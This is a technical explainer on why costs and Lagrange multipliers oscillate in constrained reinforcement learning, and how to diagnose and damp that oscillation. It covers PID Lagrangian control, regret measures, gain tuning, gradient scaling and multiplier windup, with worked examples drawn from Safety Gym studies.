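Their image experiments used CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), with alternating steps and a loss known to be difficult to train. They fixed the generator's momentum at 0.5 and tried a grid of momentum values and step sizes for the discriminator. Negative discriminator momentum generally produced better samples and higher inception scores. Because the generator kept its positive momentum, this setup differs from the one in the theorem.

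### Alternation in bounded games

These proofs concern games without bounds on the variables, whereas λ cannot go below zero and a policy's probabilities must add up to 1. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof that alternation helps gradient descent-ascent under such limits. If some equilibrium gives every available move a positive probability, the error of the average over T alternating steps shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The known rate for simultaneous steps is 1/√T, so a hundred times as many steps reduce the error bound by a factor of 100 instead of 10. Without such an equilibrium, the paper proves the 1/T rate only locally.

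Nan and colleagues also computed worst-case errors numerically for runs of 5 to 50 steps and found the same difference between the two orders. But all of these results describe the average over training, so they do not replace damping.

### What carries over to constrained reinforcement learning

The rotation has the same source here. A higher λ pushes cost down and a higher cost pushes λ up, and these opposite responses form the antisymmetric part of the Jacobian. Because the Lagrangian is linear in λ, the multiplier contributes no curvature, so any damping has to come from the policy or from a change to the update rule.

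However, damping from the policy's side is not guaranteed, because S may attract in some directions of a neural network's parameters and repel in others. Balduzzi and colleagues explicitly exclude such mixed points from their analysis. The eigenvalue results of Mescheder and colleagues hold only near a solution, and an agent still discovering new routes to its goal may be far from one. PPO's policy updates also differ from the plain gradient steps in the proofs.

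A CMDP with one limit is easier to stabilize than a GAN in one respect, because it has only one multiplier, λ. A GAN's discriminator has many parameters, so its game may rotate in many planes at different speeds, which is why the GAN remedies modify the gradients of whole networks. In the CMDP, the antisymmetric part acts in a single plane, spanned by λ and the direction in parameter space that changes cost fastest. An algorithm can detect the motion in that plane from the existing cost measurements and respond by changing only the update of λ, without second derivatives of the policy. Methods that learn a separate multiplier for every state lose this advantage because they train a second network against the policy, much as a GAN does.

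## How to detect and measure oscillation and overshoot

Logging the measured cost and λ at every iteration is enough to recognize the cycle. Both curves belong in one plot, with a line at the cost limit, and each seed (a repetition of the run with different random numbers) needs its own plot.

### Reading cost and λ together

The sign to look for is the quarter-cycle lag, with λ at its peak as cost falls back through the limit. The period is the time between two upward crossings of the limit, and the amplitude is half the distance from a peak of cost to the next trough. In the undamped running example, where cost follows 25 + 10 sin(0.2t), the period is 31 iterations and the amplitude is 10. With plain dual ascent, the amplitude of λ follows from these two numbers:

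amplitude of λ = η × amplitude of cost × period / 2π

For the example, this gives 0.02 × 10 × 31.4 / 6.28 = 1. If the logged value is far from the calculated one, something else is acting on λ, such as a cap, the floor at zero or an optimizer that rescales its steps.

Smoothing can hide oscillation. In the example, a moving average over 16 iterations reduces the amplitude from 10 to about 6, and one over 31 iterations leaves an almost flat line. A moving average that uses only past values also delays the peaks, which distorts the lag between the curves.

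The quarter-cycle lag does not by itself show that λ is causing the oscillation, because a running total lags any periodic input by a quarter of a cycle. Establishing the cause takes an experiment. The most direct one is to restart training from a checkpoint with λ fixed at its average over several cycles. If the oscillation stops, the interaction between policy and multiplier caused it. The cost may still settle away from the limit. In one task, Spoor and colleagues selected a fixed multiplier for a limit of 25 and ended with an average cost of 4.75. Another test is to quadruple η, which should roughly halve the period if the interaction is the cause.

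Plotting cost alone may also mislead. When Stooke and colleagues raised the multiplier's step size to 0.1 on the Button task, the cost stopped oscillating, but the unsmoothed λ jumped between extremes for the first 500 iterations, and the final return was lower.

Watching the agent also helps. Moskovitz and colleagues did this in Catch, a game where a paddle has to catch falling balls, with a limit on time spent at the left side. When λ spiked, the agent was catching the ball but lingering on the left, and when λ dropped, it was ignoring balls that fell there.

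### Why the mean over seeds looks stable

The opening figure of the paper by Moskovitz and colleagues plots the walker task with the height limit twice, once as a mean over seeds and once as a single run. The mean looks like steady learning, and only the single run shows the swings between walking and lying down. Runs often ended at one of these extremes.

The discrepancy arises because runs with different seeds drift out of step. If eight copies of the running example have random phases, each still swings by 10 around 25, but their mean typically differs from 25 by only 2.5. The usual band of one standard error is also about 2.5 on either side, so the plot resembles a converged run with a little noise. Real runs that all start at λ = 0 begin roughly in step, so their mean has a large first swing and then smaller ones, which looks like damping even if no single run is damped.

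A band of one standard deviation would stay about 7 wide on either side, but seeds that had each settled at a different cost could produce the same band. Only the individual curves show whether the seeds are oscillating. Spoor and colleagues, who publish averages over ten seeds, warn that a method with a good average may still produce individual runs that violate the limit. In their Button results for a limit of 25, one controller had an average cost of 24.85 with a standard deviation of 8.39, so it counts as satisfying the limit even though several of the ten runs probably exceeded it.

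An extreme constraint limit can also hide oscillation. When the limit is near the lowest or highest achievable value, either the constraint or the reward dominates, so training alternates little between the two. Moskovitz and colleagues found that earlier researchers had chosen limits extreme enough to avoid oscillation on the Real-World RL Suite, a common benchmark. A stable result with those limits is therefore no evidence that a method damps oscillation.

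### What each measure misses

The table shows the common measures for three versions of the running example over 314 iterations, or ten cycles of the undamped version. As before, h is the amount of damping.

| Measure | h = 0 | h = 0.1 | h = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed positive violation: the total of max(0, cost − limit) | 1,000 | 90 | 50 |
| Share of violating iterations | 50% | 52% | 100% |
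| Mean size of violations in those iterations | 6.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Peak overshoot | 10 | 7.1 | 3.7 |
| Settling time: iterations until cost stays within 1 of the limit | never | 43 | 18 |
| Average cost | 25 | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| Average cost in the last 5% of training | 18.6 | 25 | 25 |

Average cost is the least useful of these measures, because it exactly equals the limit in the run that never settles. The share of violating iterations ranks the runs in reverse order. With h = 0.4, cost approaches the limit from above but never reaches it, so every iteration counts as a violation, however small. Counting only violations larger than 1 changes the shares to 47%, 7% and 6%.

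It is best to report the share and mean size of violations together, because a method can reduce one much more than the other. Zhang and colleagues report both in comparing PID control with their own adaptive controller on a task in which a simulated car pushes a box. With PPO, the adaptive controller reduced the share from 62% to 42% but the mean size only from 12.4 to 11.7. With another learning algorithm, DDPG, it reduced the share only from 52% to 47% but the mean size from 7.3 to 2.9. Papers also differ on whether they average over violating iterations only or over all iterations. In the undamped example, the first method gives a mean of 6.4 and the second gives 3.2.

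The sum of positive violations reflects both how often the constraint is violated and by how much. Stooke and colleagues call it the cost figure of merit and calculate it from undiscounted costs during training. In the undamped example it grows by 100 per cycle, so it is comparable only between runs of equal length. The sum is the same for one violation of 50 as for fifty violations of 1. A robot that never moves gets the best possible score, zero, so Stooke and colleagues plot the sum against final return.

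Noise inflates this sum because positive errors add to it but negative errors don't reduce it. If a policy's true cost is 25 and each estimate is typically off by 5, the sum still grows by about 2 per iteration, or roughly 630 over the period in the table. Peak overshoot is even more sensitive to noise, since it depends on a single iteration.

Cost at the end of training depends on when training stops. In the undamped run, the last 5% falls in the safe half of a cycle, so its average of 18.6 looks like over-conservatism. Stopping half a cycle later would give about 31. A longer window can hide the oscillation by averaging over whole cycles. Spoor and colleagues also score the last 5%, but their runs have 1,750 iterations, so the window covers about 88. The running example would complete almost three cycles in that time and average close to 25.

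Moskovitz and colleagues prefer a single score, the weighted reward, which is the return minus λ* times the positive violation. It detects over-conservatism, because a policy below the limit loses return without reducing the penalty, which is already zero at the limit. It is much less sensitive to violations. In the undamped example, each extra unit of cost adds one unit of reward and λ* is 1, so a policy with a cost of 35 scores the same as the optimal one.

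### Regret with and without cancellation

Theoretical papers use regret, the total shortfall over K episodes compared with the best policy that respects the limit. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two ways of totalling violations:

signed total = Σ vₖ

positive total = Σ max(0, vₖ)

A safe episode offsets an unsafe one in the signed total, which Efroni and colleagues call error cancellation. After ten cycles of the undamped example, the signed total is 0, while the positive total, which counts only violations, is 1,000. Efroni and colleagues bounded the positive total for algorithms based on linear programming, but they could bound only the signed total for their two Lagrangian algorithms. They left open whether a stronger guarantee was possible.

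The signed total is much easier to bound because λ is itself a running total. The signed total equals (λ_K − λ₀)/η, or is at most that value if λ has touched its floor at zero. If λ stays bounded during a run, the signed total does too, however widely cost swings.

Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) call the two versions weak and strong regret in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*. Weak regret can be zero even if every second episode is unsafe. They object to this because driving too carefully in one episode does not make up for crashing into a wall in the one before.

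In tests on small random CMDPs with five states, five actions and a constraint that conflicts with the reward, the standard algorithm had lower weak regret than the damped version but higher strong regret. Even its strong-regret curve appeared to be flattening. Only a plot of each episode's violation showed that the oscillation was continuing, which meant that strong regret would keep growing in proportion to the number of episodes.

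A higher learning rate made the oscillation faster but no smaller. This differs from the results of Stooke and colleagues because this algorithm uses one step size for both the policy and the multiplier. Scaling both updates by the same factor speeds up the cycle without changing its path.

The damped algorithm's strong regret grows at most in proportion to K^0.93, ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound is weak, because ten times as many episodes lower the guaranteed average violation by only about 15%. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) presents an earlier, computationally slower method with a bound proportional to √K. In *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, Zuo, Wang and He (2026) prove that the total of the positive violations can stay nearly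 constant as training continues. They cite automated anaesthesia, where a few severe violations may cause irreversible harm, as a case where averaging makes no sense.

Signed totals remain common. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) notes that most guarantees for these methods still cover weak regret, averages, or a mixture of all policies from training instead of the final policy. Even a metric that takes the positive part can let errors cancel. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) bounds a "soft violation" that takes the positive part only after adding up the episodes.

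### Telling oscillation from other faults

Several other faults keep cost away from the limit. Each row of the table gives a change that should have a visible effect if the suspected cause is correct.

| Cost and λ in the log | Likely cause | What to change | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both swing, with λ a quarter-cycle behind | Oscillation | Fix λ at its average | The swing stops |
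| Cost levels off above the limit, λ keeps climbing | Infeasible limit | Raise the limit | λ stops climbing and cost meets the new limit |
| Cost stays above the limit, λ is flat at its maximum | Cap on λ too low | Raise the cap | λ rises further and cost falls to the limit |
| Cost is steady but off the limit, λ is steady and above zero | Biased critic in the λ update | Update λ from measured episode costs | Cost moves to the limit |
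| Cost jumps irregularly, with no period | Sampling noise | Collect four times as many episodes per iteration | The jumps shrink by half |

λ can reach its cap either because the limit is infeasible or because the cap is too low. Raising the cap distinguishes the two cases, unless it is already high. Dividing by 1 + λ leaves a third of the weight on reward at a cap of 2 and about 1% at a cap of 100, so raising the cap beyond 100 changes almost nothing. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step, Müller and colleagues give a theoretical upper bound on λ*, equal to the episode length divided by the margin by which some policy can stay below the limit. With 1,000 steps, a limit of 25 and a policy that incurs no cost, λ* is at most 40.

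Training a policy to minimize cost alone gives a direct estimate of the lowest achievable cost. A sweep over fixed multipliers gives similar information. In the eight tasks studied by Spoor and colleagues, cost fell as λ rose, so the costs at the largest multipliers indicate which limits are realistic.

A biased critic produces a steady offset only if the λ update uses the critic's predictions, as in the agents of Moskovitz and colleagues. They found that larger errors in these predictions left the final policy and multiplier much further from the solution in a two-state test problem. PPO-Lagrangian updates λ from measured costs, so a poor critic instead weakens the policy's response to λ, which may look like an infeasible limit. In either case, comparing the critic's predictions with the costs of new episodes exposes the error. The predictions and costs must be discounted the same way. At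 a discount factor of 0.99, a cost of 25 spread evenly over 1,000 steps has a discounted value of only about 2.5, and an update that compares this value with a limit of 25 will drive λ to zero.

Collecting several batches of episodes with the policy and λ frozen measures sampling noise by itself. The noise is the spread in average cost between batches, and any larger variation during training has another source. In a weakly damped run, noise also sustains the oscillation, so collecting more episodes may reduce its amplitude without changing its period. A run that responds this way needs more damping as well as better cost estimates.

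## Adding proportional and derivative terms: the PID Lagrangian method

If the interaction between the policy and the multiplier λ makes cost oscillate, the run needs more damping. Stooke and colleagues add damping by changing only the formula for λ. Their PID Lagrangian method keeps the running total of violations and adds two terms, one for the current violation and one for the latest rise in cost. The policy update, the critics and the division by 1 + λ stay the same as in PPO-Lagrangian.

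### The update, line by line

Before training, the user chooses three non-negative gains, and the program sets the integral I and the previous cost J_prev to zero. In each iteration, the program receives a new cost estimate J_C and calculates

Δ = J_C − d

∂ = max(0, J_C − J_prev)

I ← max(0, I + Δ)

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

The algorithm then stores J_C as J_prev for the next iteration and passes λ to the policy update. When K_P and K_D are zero, the method is dual ascent.

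The table applies the rule to the four batches from the dual ascent example, with a limit of 25, K_I = 0.01, K_P = 0.02 and no derivative term.

| Cost | Δ | I | λ with dual ascent | λ with the proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 35 | 35 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| 45 | 20 | 55 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 25 | 0 | 55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 15 | −10 | 45 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The proportional term triples the first increase in λ. In the second batch, λ falls even though cost is still 20 above the limit, because the violation has shrunk quickly. Sohrabi and colleagues show that λ falls when the new violation is less than K_P/(K_P + K_I) (here two thirds) of the previous one. Dual ascent would keep raising λ until the violation was gone.

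The maximum on I stops a long safe period from building up a negative total. Suppose an untrained robot barely moves and has a cost of 5 for 20 iterations. Without this maximum, I would fall to −400, and later violations of 10 per iteration would take 40 iterations to bring it back to zero.

Because the maximum keeps ∂ from going below zero, the derivative term raises λ when cost is rising and has no effect when cost is falling.

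The last maximum keeps λ from becoming negative, which the proportional term could otherwise cause whenever cost is below the limit. If K_I I is 1, K_P is 0.2 and cost is 8 below the limit, the sum is −0.6, so the maximum sets λ to zero. But the stored total I remains positive, so the penalty returns before cost reaches the limit again.

Because J_prev starts at zero, the derivative at the first update equals the entire cost of the first batch. If that cost is 60 and K_D = 0.5, the derivative term would add 30 to λ. OmniSafe smooths the costs and compares each one with a value from several iterations earlier, but its history also starts with a zero, so the derivative stays inflated until that zero drops out.

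Another possible source of error is a comment in the OmniSafe code, which gives the rule as an increment, with all three terms added to the previous λ. The code itself recalculates λ from the three terms in every iteration. Anyone who implemented the comment would accumulate the proportional term, turning it into a second integral term that provides no damping.

### Where the extra damping comes from

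The effect on oscillation follows from the equations of Platt and Barr, with g as the violation and x as the policy's parameters. In continuous time, a λ that contains K_P g changes at the rate

dλ/dt = K_I g + K_P dg/dt

The violation changes only because x moves, so dg/dt = ∇gᵀ dx/dt. Differentiating the policy's equation and substituting this rate gives

d²x/dt² + (A + K_P ∇g∇gᵀ) dx/dt + K_I g∇g = 0

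This is the oscillator of Platt and Barr with one more term in the damping matrix. (Stooke and colleagues write the term as β∇g∇gᵀ, with β for K_P.)

The new term cannot reduce damping, because its contribution for any direction of motion u is K_P uᵀ∇g∇gᵀu = K_P (∇gᵀu)², a square times a non-negative gain. The system loses an additional K_P (dg/dt)² of energy per unit of time, so damping is strongest when cost is changing fastest. The term vanishes when the system is at rest with zero violation, so it leaves the solution unchanged, whereas the entropy bonus and quadratic term of Ding and colleagues damp the swings but slightly change the solution.

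This friction damps only movement along ∇g, the direction in which cost changes. Near a solution this is usually enough, because the troublesome downward curvature lies in directions that break the constraint. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that every sufficiently regular local solution becomes stable once K_P is large enough and the step sizes are small enough, and that the local oscillation disappears above some finite K_P. Their proof assumes one gradient step on the policy for each update of λ, whereas Stooke and colleagues made eight passes over each batch, so the proof supports the Stooke method only by analogy.

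Adding a quadratic penalty on the violation is an older way to get similar damping. Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, shows that with plain gradient steps this penalty leads to the same proportional-integral rule.

### What the derivative term changes

With an integral and a derivative term, λ changes at the rate K_I g + K_D d²g/dt². The second derivative of g has two parts:

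d²g/dt² = ∇gᵀ d²x/dt² + (dx/dt)ᵀ∇²g (dx/dt)

The first part contains the acceleration of x, so after substitution the acceleration appears twice. Collecting the terms gives

B d²x/dt² + A dx/dt + (K_I g + K_D (dx/dt)ᵀ∇²g (dx/dt)) ∇g = 0

where B is the identity matrix plus K_D ∇g∇gᵀ. In the picture of a weight on a spring, B makes the weight heavier in the direction in which cost changes. The spring and the friction are still there, but they have more mass to move. Multiplying the equation by the inverse of B shows the same thing as a loss of force. Along ∇g, both the damping and the pull toward the limit shrink by a factor of 1 + K_D|∇g|².

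The derivative term therefore slows changes in cost without damping them. The remaining term depends on the square of the speed and on how the constraint curves along the path. It may push cost up or down, which Stooke and colleagues warn may make the method prone to instability.

### The running example with more gains

In the running example, cost changes by 2(1 − λ) per iteration, K_I is 0.02 and cost swings between 15 and 35. The squared length of the cost gradient is 2, so the proportional term adds damping of 2K_P, and the violation v obeys

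d²v/dt² + 2K_P dv/dt + 0.04v = 0

The swings disappear when 2K_P reaches 0.4, so K_P = 0.2 gives critical damping, the smallest amount that prevents any swing. The solution is then

v = 2t e^(−0.2t)

which peaks at 3.7 in iteration 5 and returns to zero without crossing it. At the peak, λ is exactly 1, of which the proportional term supplies 0.74 and the integral only 0.26. As the violation fades, the integral takes over. λ rises no higher than 1.14, compared with 2 under dual ascent.

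The table shows other combinations. The derivative counts only increases, as in the published algorithm, and time is continuous.

| K_P | K_D | First peak of cost | First trough | Summed positive violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 35 | 15 | 100 in every cycle |
| 0.1 | 0 | 30.5 | 24.1 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 28.7 | none | 50 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 27.2 | none | 50 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 32.1 | 17.9 | 85 in every cycle |
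| 0.2 | 0.5 | 28.2 | none | 50 |

With K_D = 0.5 and no proportional term, cost initially climbs by 1 per iteration instead of 2, and the peak violation falls from 10 to about 7. The swings still don't shrink over time, which matches the derivation.

Combining K_P = 0.2 with K_D = 0.5 lowers the peak a little further. The derivative counts only increases, so it slows the rise and leaves the fall fully damped. If it also counted decreases, the added mass would weaken the friction during the fall too, and this combination would no longer be critically damped.

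No choice of K_P or K_D brings the total violation below 50. Once cost is back at the limit and steady, the proportional and derivative terms are zero, so the integral term has to supply the whole λ* of 1, which takes a total violation of 1/K_I = 1/0.02 = 50. The extra terms keep the violation from recurring every cycle, but reducing the total requires raising K_I or starting with λ closer to λ*. Quadrupling K_I to 0.08 and doubling K_P to 0.4 reduces the total to 12.5 and the peak violation to 1.8, but makes λ respond more strongly to noise.

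If λ* suddenly rises from 1 to 2 during training, K_P = 0.2 again limits the violation to 3.7. A steady rise in λ* still leaves cost above the limit, as it does under dual ascent.

### The Safety Gym experiments

Stooke and colleagues tested the method on four Safety Gym tasks: Goal with a simple point robot (cost limit 25), Button with a car (limit 50), and both Goal and Button with the four-legged Doggo robot (limits 50 and 200). In Button, the robot must press a highlighted button among several. Unconstrained PPO exceeded the limit in all four tasks, so none of the limits was trivial. Each iteration ran 104 copies of the environment for 128 steps, so the cost estimate came from the roughly 13 episodes that ended during the iteration. The baseline also used separate critics and the division by 1 + λ, so the comparison isolates the rule for updating λ.

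The main experiment varied K_I from 0.0001 to 1 in factors of ten, with K_P at 0, 0.25 and 1, and averaged four runs per setting. Without the proportional term, cost oscillated or overshot and settled slowly in most environments. On the Doggo Goal task, both positive values of K_P reduced most of the oscillation to the noise level for K_I above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high for K_I below 0.1. In all four tasks, the proportional term lowered the summed violation for K_I below 0.1. At higher K_I, the fast integral term dominated and K_P made little difference.

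The results are available only as curves, so we can't give an exact percentage by which violations fell. The curves for summed violation have logarithmic axes that span at least three powers of ten, which suggests that the choice of gains matters a great deal. Averages over four runs could also hide oscillation in individual runs. One figure plots individual runs instead, for the Doggo Button task at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. With K_I = 0.01, cost oscillated at K_P = 0 but not at K_P = 1.

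For the Doggo Goal task, Stooke and colleagues also plotted final return against summed violation, with one point for each setting. The best points form a frontier along which reducing violation also reduces return. Adding the proportional term moved this frontier into a region of high return and low violation that no value of K_I had reached without it. This is the most useful result for a designer, because raising K_I alone also reduces oscillation but did not reach this region.

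The Doggo Button runs show why a high K_I is a poor substitute for a proportional term. λ jumped between extremes when K_I was 0.1. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, λ stayed fairly steady despite the noise, so the policy could learn from reward in every iteration, and its final return was higher.

The derivative term was tested less extensively. On the Doggo Button task with a limit of 200, K_D values between 2 and 5 removed the overshoot both without a proportional term and with K_P = 2. They also slowed the approach to the limit. Two further experiments raised the limit during training, from 10 to 35 for the point robot and from 50 to 100 for the car. With K_D at 1 or 5, cost overshot the new limit less and rose toward it more gradually, which gives a human supervisor more time to intervene.

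These results also appear only as curves, in plots labelled K_I = 1. If that value is on the same scale as in the main experiment, it is well above the useful range, and we can learn little from the results about what K_D adds to a well-chosen K_I and K_P.

### Setting the gains

Stooke and colleagues tuned their controllers by hand. The analysis and the experiments support doing this in a fixed order, starting with K_I while K_P and K_D are zero. The first goal is a K_I that brings average cost to the limit within an acceptable time, and slow swings are not yet a problem. If λ jumps between extremes while cost looks steady and return drops, K_I is too high. In the main experiment, values of 0.001 and 0.01 avoided both problems on the Doggo Goal task once K_P was positive. These values are a rough guide at best, because the listed settings include a cost scale of 1/10 and gains depend on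 the units of cost.

The next step is to raise K_P until the swings stop. The log from the first step supplies a starting value. Sohrabi and colleagues derive the critical K_P for a problem with one variable and one constraint, and if the problem has no friction of its own, their formula reduces to

K_P = K_I × period / π

In the running example, the period is 31.4 iterations, so the formula gives K_P = 0.02 × 31.4 / π = 0.2. A problem with some damping of its own needs a smaller K_P. Quadrupling K_I halves the period, so the required K_P only doubles, but any change to K_I still requires a new K_P.

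The most common sign that K_P may be too high is a noisy λ. If cost estimates are typically off by 5, K_P = 0.2 shifts λ by about 1 in each iteration, while the integral term shifts it by 0.1. The proportional shift lasts only one iteration, but it is as large as λ*, which is why Stooke and colleagues smoothed the violation before applying K_P.

Another sign is that the cost jumps from one side of the limit to the other in consecutive iterations. In the running example, when K_P is above 0.5, the proportional correction from one batch is larger than the violation it responds to. Once K_P reaches about 1, the jumps no longer die out.

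The third sign is a cost that falls slowly toward the limit from above. At K_P = 0.4, the cost in the example takes 63 iterations to come within 0.1 of the limit, twice as long as at 0.2. When K_P is large, the remaining violation shrinks by only about K_I/K_P of its size per iteration. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove more generally that a larger K_P gives more damping, but that a very large one makes the problem ill-conditioned, so some errors disappear much more slowly than others.

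Sohrabi and colleagues observed both sides of this trade-off outside reinforcement learning. They trained an image classifier that could keep at most 30% of the connections in each layer. With gradient ascent on the multipliers, the result was over-conservative, with layers ending 5 to 28 percentage points below the limit. With K_P = 8, the layers ended between 1.7 points below and 0.1 above it, and test accuracy rose from 84.1% to 86.2%. In a related test with a single limit for the whole network, raising K_P steadily reduced the overshoot until the network no longer met the limit. Because of this steady trend, they suggest finding K_P by bisection, starting from one value that is too low and one that is too high.

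They also recommend a different order, starting with a large K_P and then trying several values of K_I around a step size that works for gradient ascent, because a large K_P widens the range of K_I values that converge. This order suits problems with exact constraint measurements, like most of theirs, but starting with a large K_P is riskier when episode costs are noisy.

K_D is the last gain to tune, and only if cost still overshoots after the oscillation has stopped. If K_D is too high, λ spikes after every small rise in cost. In the running example, with K_D = 1, λ alternates between about 0 and 2 from one iteration to the next.

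Noise in the cost estimates raises λ on average through the derivative term, because random increases raise λ but random decreases do not lower it. With estimates typically off by 5, an unsmoothed derivative with K_D = 0.5 adds about 1.4 to λ on average, even if the true cost is constant. The integral can compensate for a bias smaller than λ*, but this one is larger and drives cost below the limit. If λ is spiky, the integral is near zero and cost is well under the limit, K_D is the likely cause. The smoothing and 15-iteration comparison that Stooke and colleagues used would reduce the bias to about 0.3. The longer comparison also makes the measured rise up to 15 times as large, so a K_D chosen for one delay is not valid for another.

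Zhang and colleagues show that the effect of the derivative gain, K_D, may be unpredictable. In a task where a simulated car had to push a box, the share of violations was 51% at K_D = 1 and 99.8% at K_D = 0.001. On a Button task, the mean violation was smallest at K_D = 0.1, the middle of three values, and twice as large at K_D = 1. Belouadah and colleagues identify the additional settings as the drawback of PID control. The derivative term accounts for three of these settings: its gain, smoothing and delay.

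### Gradient-norm scaling

Gains that work for one task may fail on another just because the rewards have different units. If every reward is multiplied by ten, λ* also increases tenfold, and K_I, K_P, K_D and the initial λ must all increase tenfold to produce the same training run.

Stooke and colleagues remove this dependence by rescaling the cost gradient before combining it with the reward gradient. The policy then follows

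(1 − u) ∇J − u s ∇J_C, where u = λ/(1 + λ) and s = |∇J| / |∇J_C|

The factor s is the length of the reward gradient divided by the length of the cost gradient. Multiplying the cost gradient by s makes the two equally long, so at λ = 1 they have equal influence on the policy whatever their units. If rewards grow tenfold, so does s, and the balance at any given λ stays the same.

The rescaling also moves λ* to 1. When the limit is active at the solution, ∇J = λ*∇J_C, so the ratio of the gradients' lengths is the old λ*. With s in the formula, the two gradient terms cancel at λ = 1. This makes 1 a natural starting value for λ, although Stooke and colleagues started at zero in their tests.

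They tested the scaling on the point robot's Goal task with a limit of 25, multiplying all rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10. Without the scaling, and with K_I = 0.001 and K_P = 0.1, training differed greatly between the three reward sizes, and at the largest, λ had not reached its final value by the end of the run. With the scaling, the curves for cost, return and λ were almost identical. In further runs without the scaling, changing K_I and the rewards by the same factor left training unchanged, which confirmed the cause of the differences. Results were similar for other gains and for the Doggo Goal task.

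An alternative ratio uses KL divergence to compare how much the policy's action probabilities would change under a reward-only update and under a cost-only update. It also worked, but the training curves matched less closely than with the gradient ratio. The gradient ratio needs only quantities that the algorithm already computes. Stooke and colleagues smoothed it across iterations but did not use it in their main experiments, so the results for K_P and K_D do not depend on it.

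The scaling makes the gains independent of the units of reward but not of the units of cost. If every hazard step counted as 10 instead of 1 and the limit rose from 25 to 250, λ* would remain 1, but each violation entering the controller would be ten times as large, so all three gains would have to be divided by ten.

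## Limiting a multiplier that has grown too large

PID control damps the swings around the limit, but its integral term still adds up violations from the start of training. A long early violation may cause what control engineers call windup, in which this total grows far beyond what the task needs and cost then stays too low until the total falls again.

### Why λ rises quickly and falls slowly

Suppose an untrained robot's cost stays at 125 for 40 iterations, against a limit of 25. With K_I = 0.01 and no other terms, each violation of 100 raises λ by 1, so λ reaches 40. The penalty then takes effect and cost drops to zero. Because cost cannot go any lower, λ falls by at most 0.01 × 25 = 0.25 per iteration and takes 160 iterations to return to zero. If λ had been capped at 5, its return would take 20 iterations. The longer benchmark runs in OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* have 500 iterations,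 so the uncapped return would take up about a third of training.

This happens because the violation can go much further above zero than below it. In Safety Gym, an episode's cost lies between 0 and 1,000, so with a limit of 25 the violation lies between −25 and 975, and λ can rise up to 39 times as fast as it can fall. Stricter limits slow the fall further. With a limit of 5, the fall from 40 would take 800 iterations, and with a limit of zero, dual ascent could never lower λ.

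A proportional term with K_P = 0.2 subtracts 5 from λ while cost is zero, which shortens the recovery only slightly, from 160 iterations to 140.

### A policy that stops acting

When the policy update divides by 1 + λ, a multiplier of 40 gives the reward 2.4% of the total weight. The reward's share stays below 10% until λ falls to 9, which takes 124 iterations. During that time the policy learns almost exclusively to avoid cost, and the easiest way for many robots to do that is to stop moving.

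The robot may stay still even after λ has returned to zero. Its policy samples actions around a mean, and training under a high penalty may have reduced the randomness of those samples. A robot that barely moves reaches no goals, so its episodes contain little reward to learn from. Safety Gym's reward for approaching the goal makes recovery easier than in a task that rewards only completion. If λ, cost and return are all close to zero in the log, the penalty is no longer keeping the robot still. Training then needs more exploration, or a restart from an earlier checkpoint with a cap on λ.

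Some of OmniSafe's benchmark results look like a collapse of this kind. On a Button task with a car and a cost limit of 25, its PPO version of the PID Lagrangian method had an average return of −1.36 and a cost of 14.62, compared with a return of 17.51 and a cost of 374 for unconstrained PPO. The limit alone does not explain the low return, because a method that ends an episode once its cost reaches the limit had a return of 4.47. OmniSafe did not publish λ with these results, so windup is only one possible cause.

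### Choosing a cap from a safe policy

A cap on λ must be higher than the correct multiplier λ*, which the designer doesn't know. But any policy that stays strictly below the constraint limit gives an upper bound on λ*. The existence of such a policy is called Slater's condition, and the bound is called the Slater bound.

Let π₀ be a policy with cost d − m, where m is its margin below the limit, and let π* be the optimal policy. At the solution, no policy has a higher Lagrangian than π*, and the penalty term for π* is zero. Therefore

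J(π₀) + λ* m ≤ J(π*)

and rearranging gives

λ* ≤ (J(π*) − J(π₀)) / m

J(π*) is also unknown, but the best unconstrained return is at least as high, so it can be used instead. The earlier bound of 40, for rewards between 0 and 1, comes from setting the difference between the two returns to its largest possible value, 1,000.

In the Goal task with the point robot, the best unconstrained method in OmniSafe's benchmark had a return of 27.2. A robot that never moves has a return of about zero and, if it starts outside the hazards, a cost of zero. With a cost limit of 25, the optimal multiplier λ* is therefore at most 27.2/25, or about 1.1. Since 27.2 is an estimate of the best possible return, a cap of 2 or 3 is safer than a cap of 1.1.

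For a simulated cheetah with a speed limit, the best unconstrained return was 6,922. The same calculation then gives a very different bound of 277, so a cap of 100 might be too low. If several safe policies are available, the designer can use the one that gives the smallest bound.

These bounds apply only if training uses reward and cost in their original units. OmniSafe can optionally standardize the reward advantages, which divides both the advantages and λ* by the advantages' standard deviation. With the gradient-norm scaling of Stooke and colleagues, λ* is close to 1 regardless of the units.

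If the cap is below λ*, the method becomes a fixed penalty that is too small. In the running example with friction h = 0.1 and λ* = 1, a cap of 0.8 leaves cost at 29 permanently. Without friction, cost would rise by 0.4 per iteration as long as the example's rules hold. A cap that is high enough at first may become too low if λ* rises.

A tight cap also makes the swings smaller. In the undamped example, λ rises to 2 without a cap. With a cap of 1.5, cost still peaks at 35 once, but after that it swings between 20 and 30 instead of 15 and 35. The swings never die out, because the cap provides no damping once λ stops reaching it.

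### Keeping the integral in step with the output

In dual ascent, λ is itself the running total, so capping λ also caps the total. In a PID controller, the integral is separate from λ and can keep growing if only the output is capped. In the windup example, an output cap of 5 would hold λ at 5 while the integral term rose to 40. After cost dropped to zero, λ would stay at 5 for another 140 iterations and then take 20 more to reach zero, so the cap would reduce the penalty without ending it sooner.

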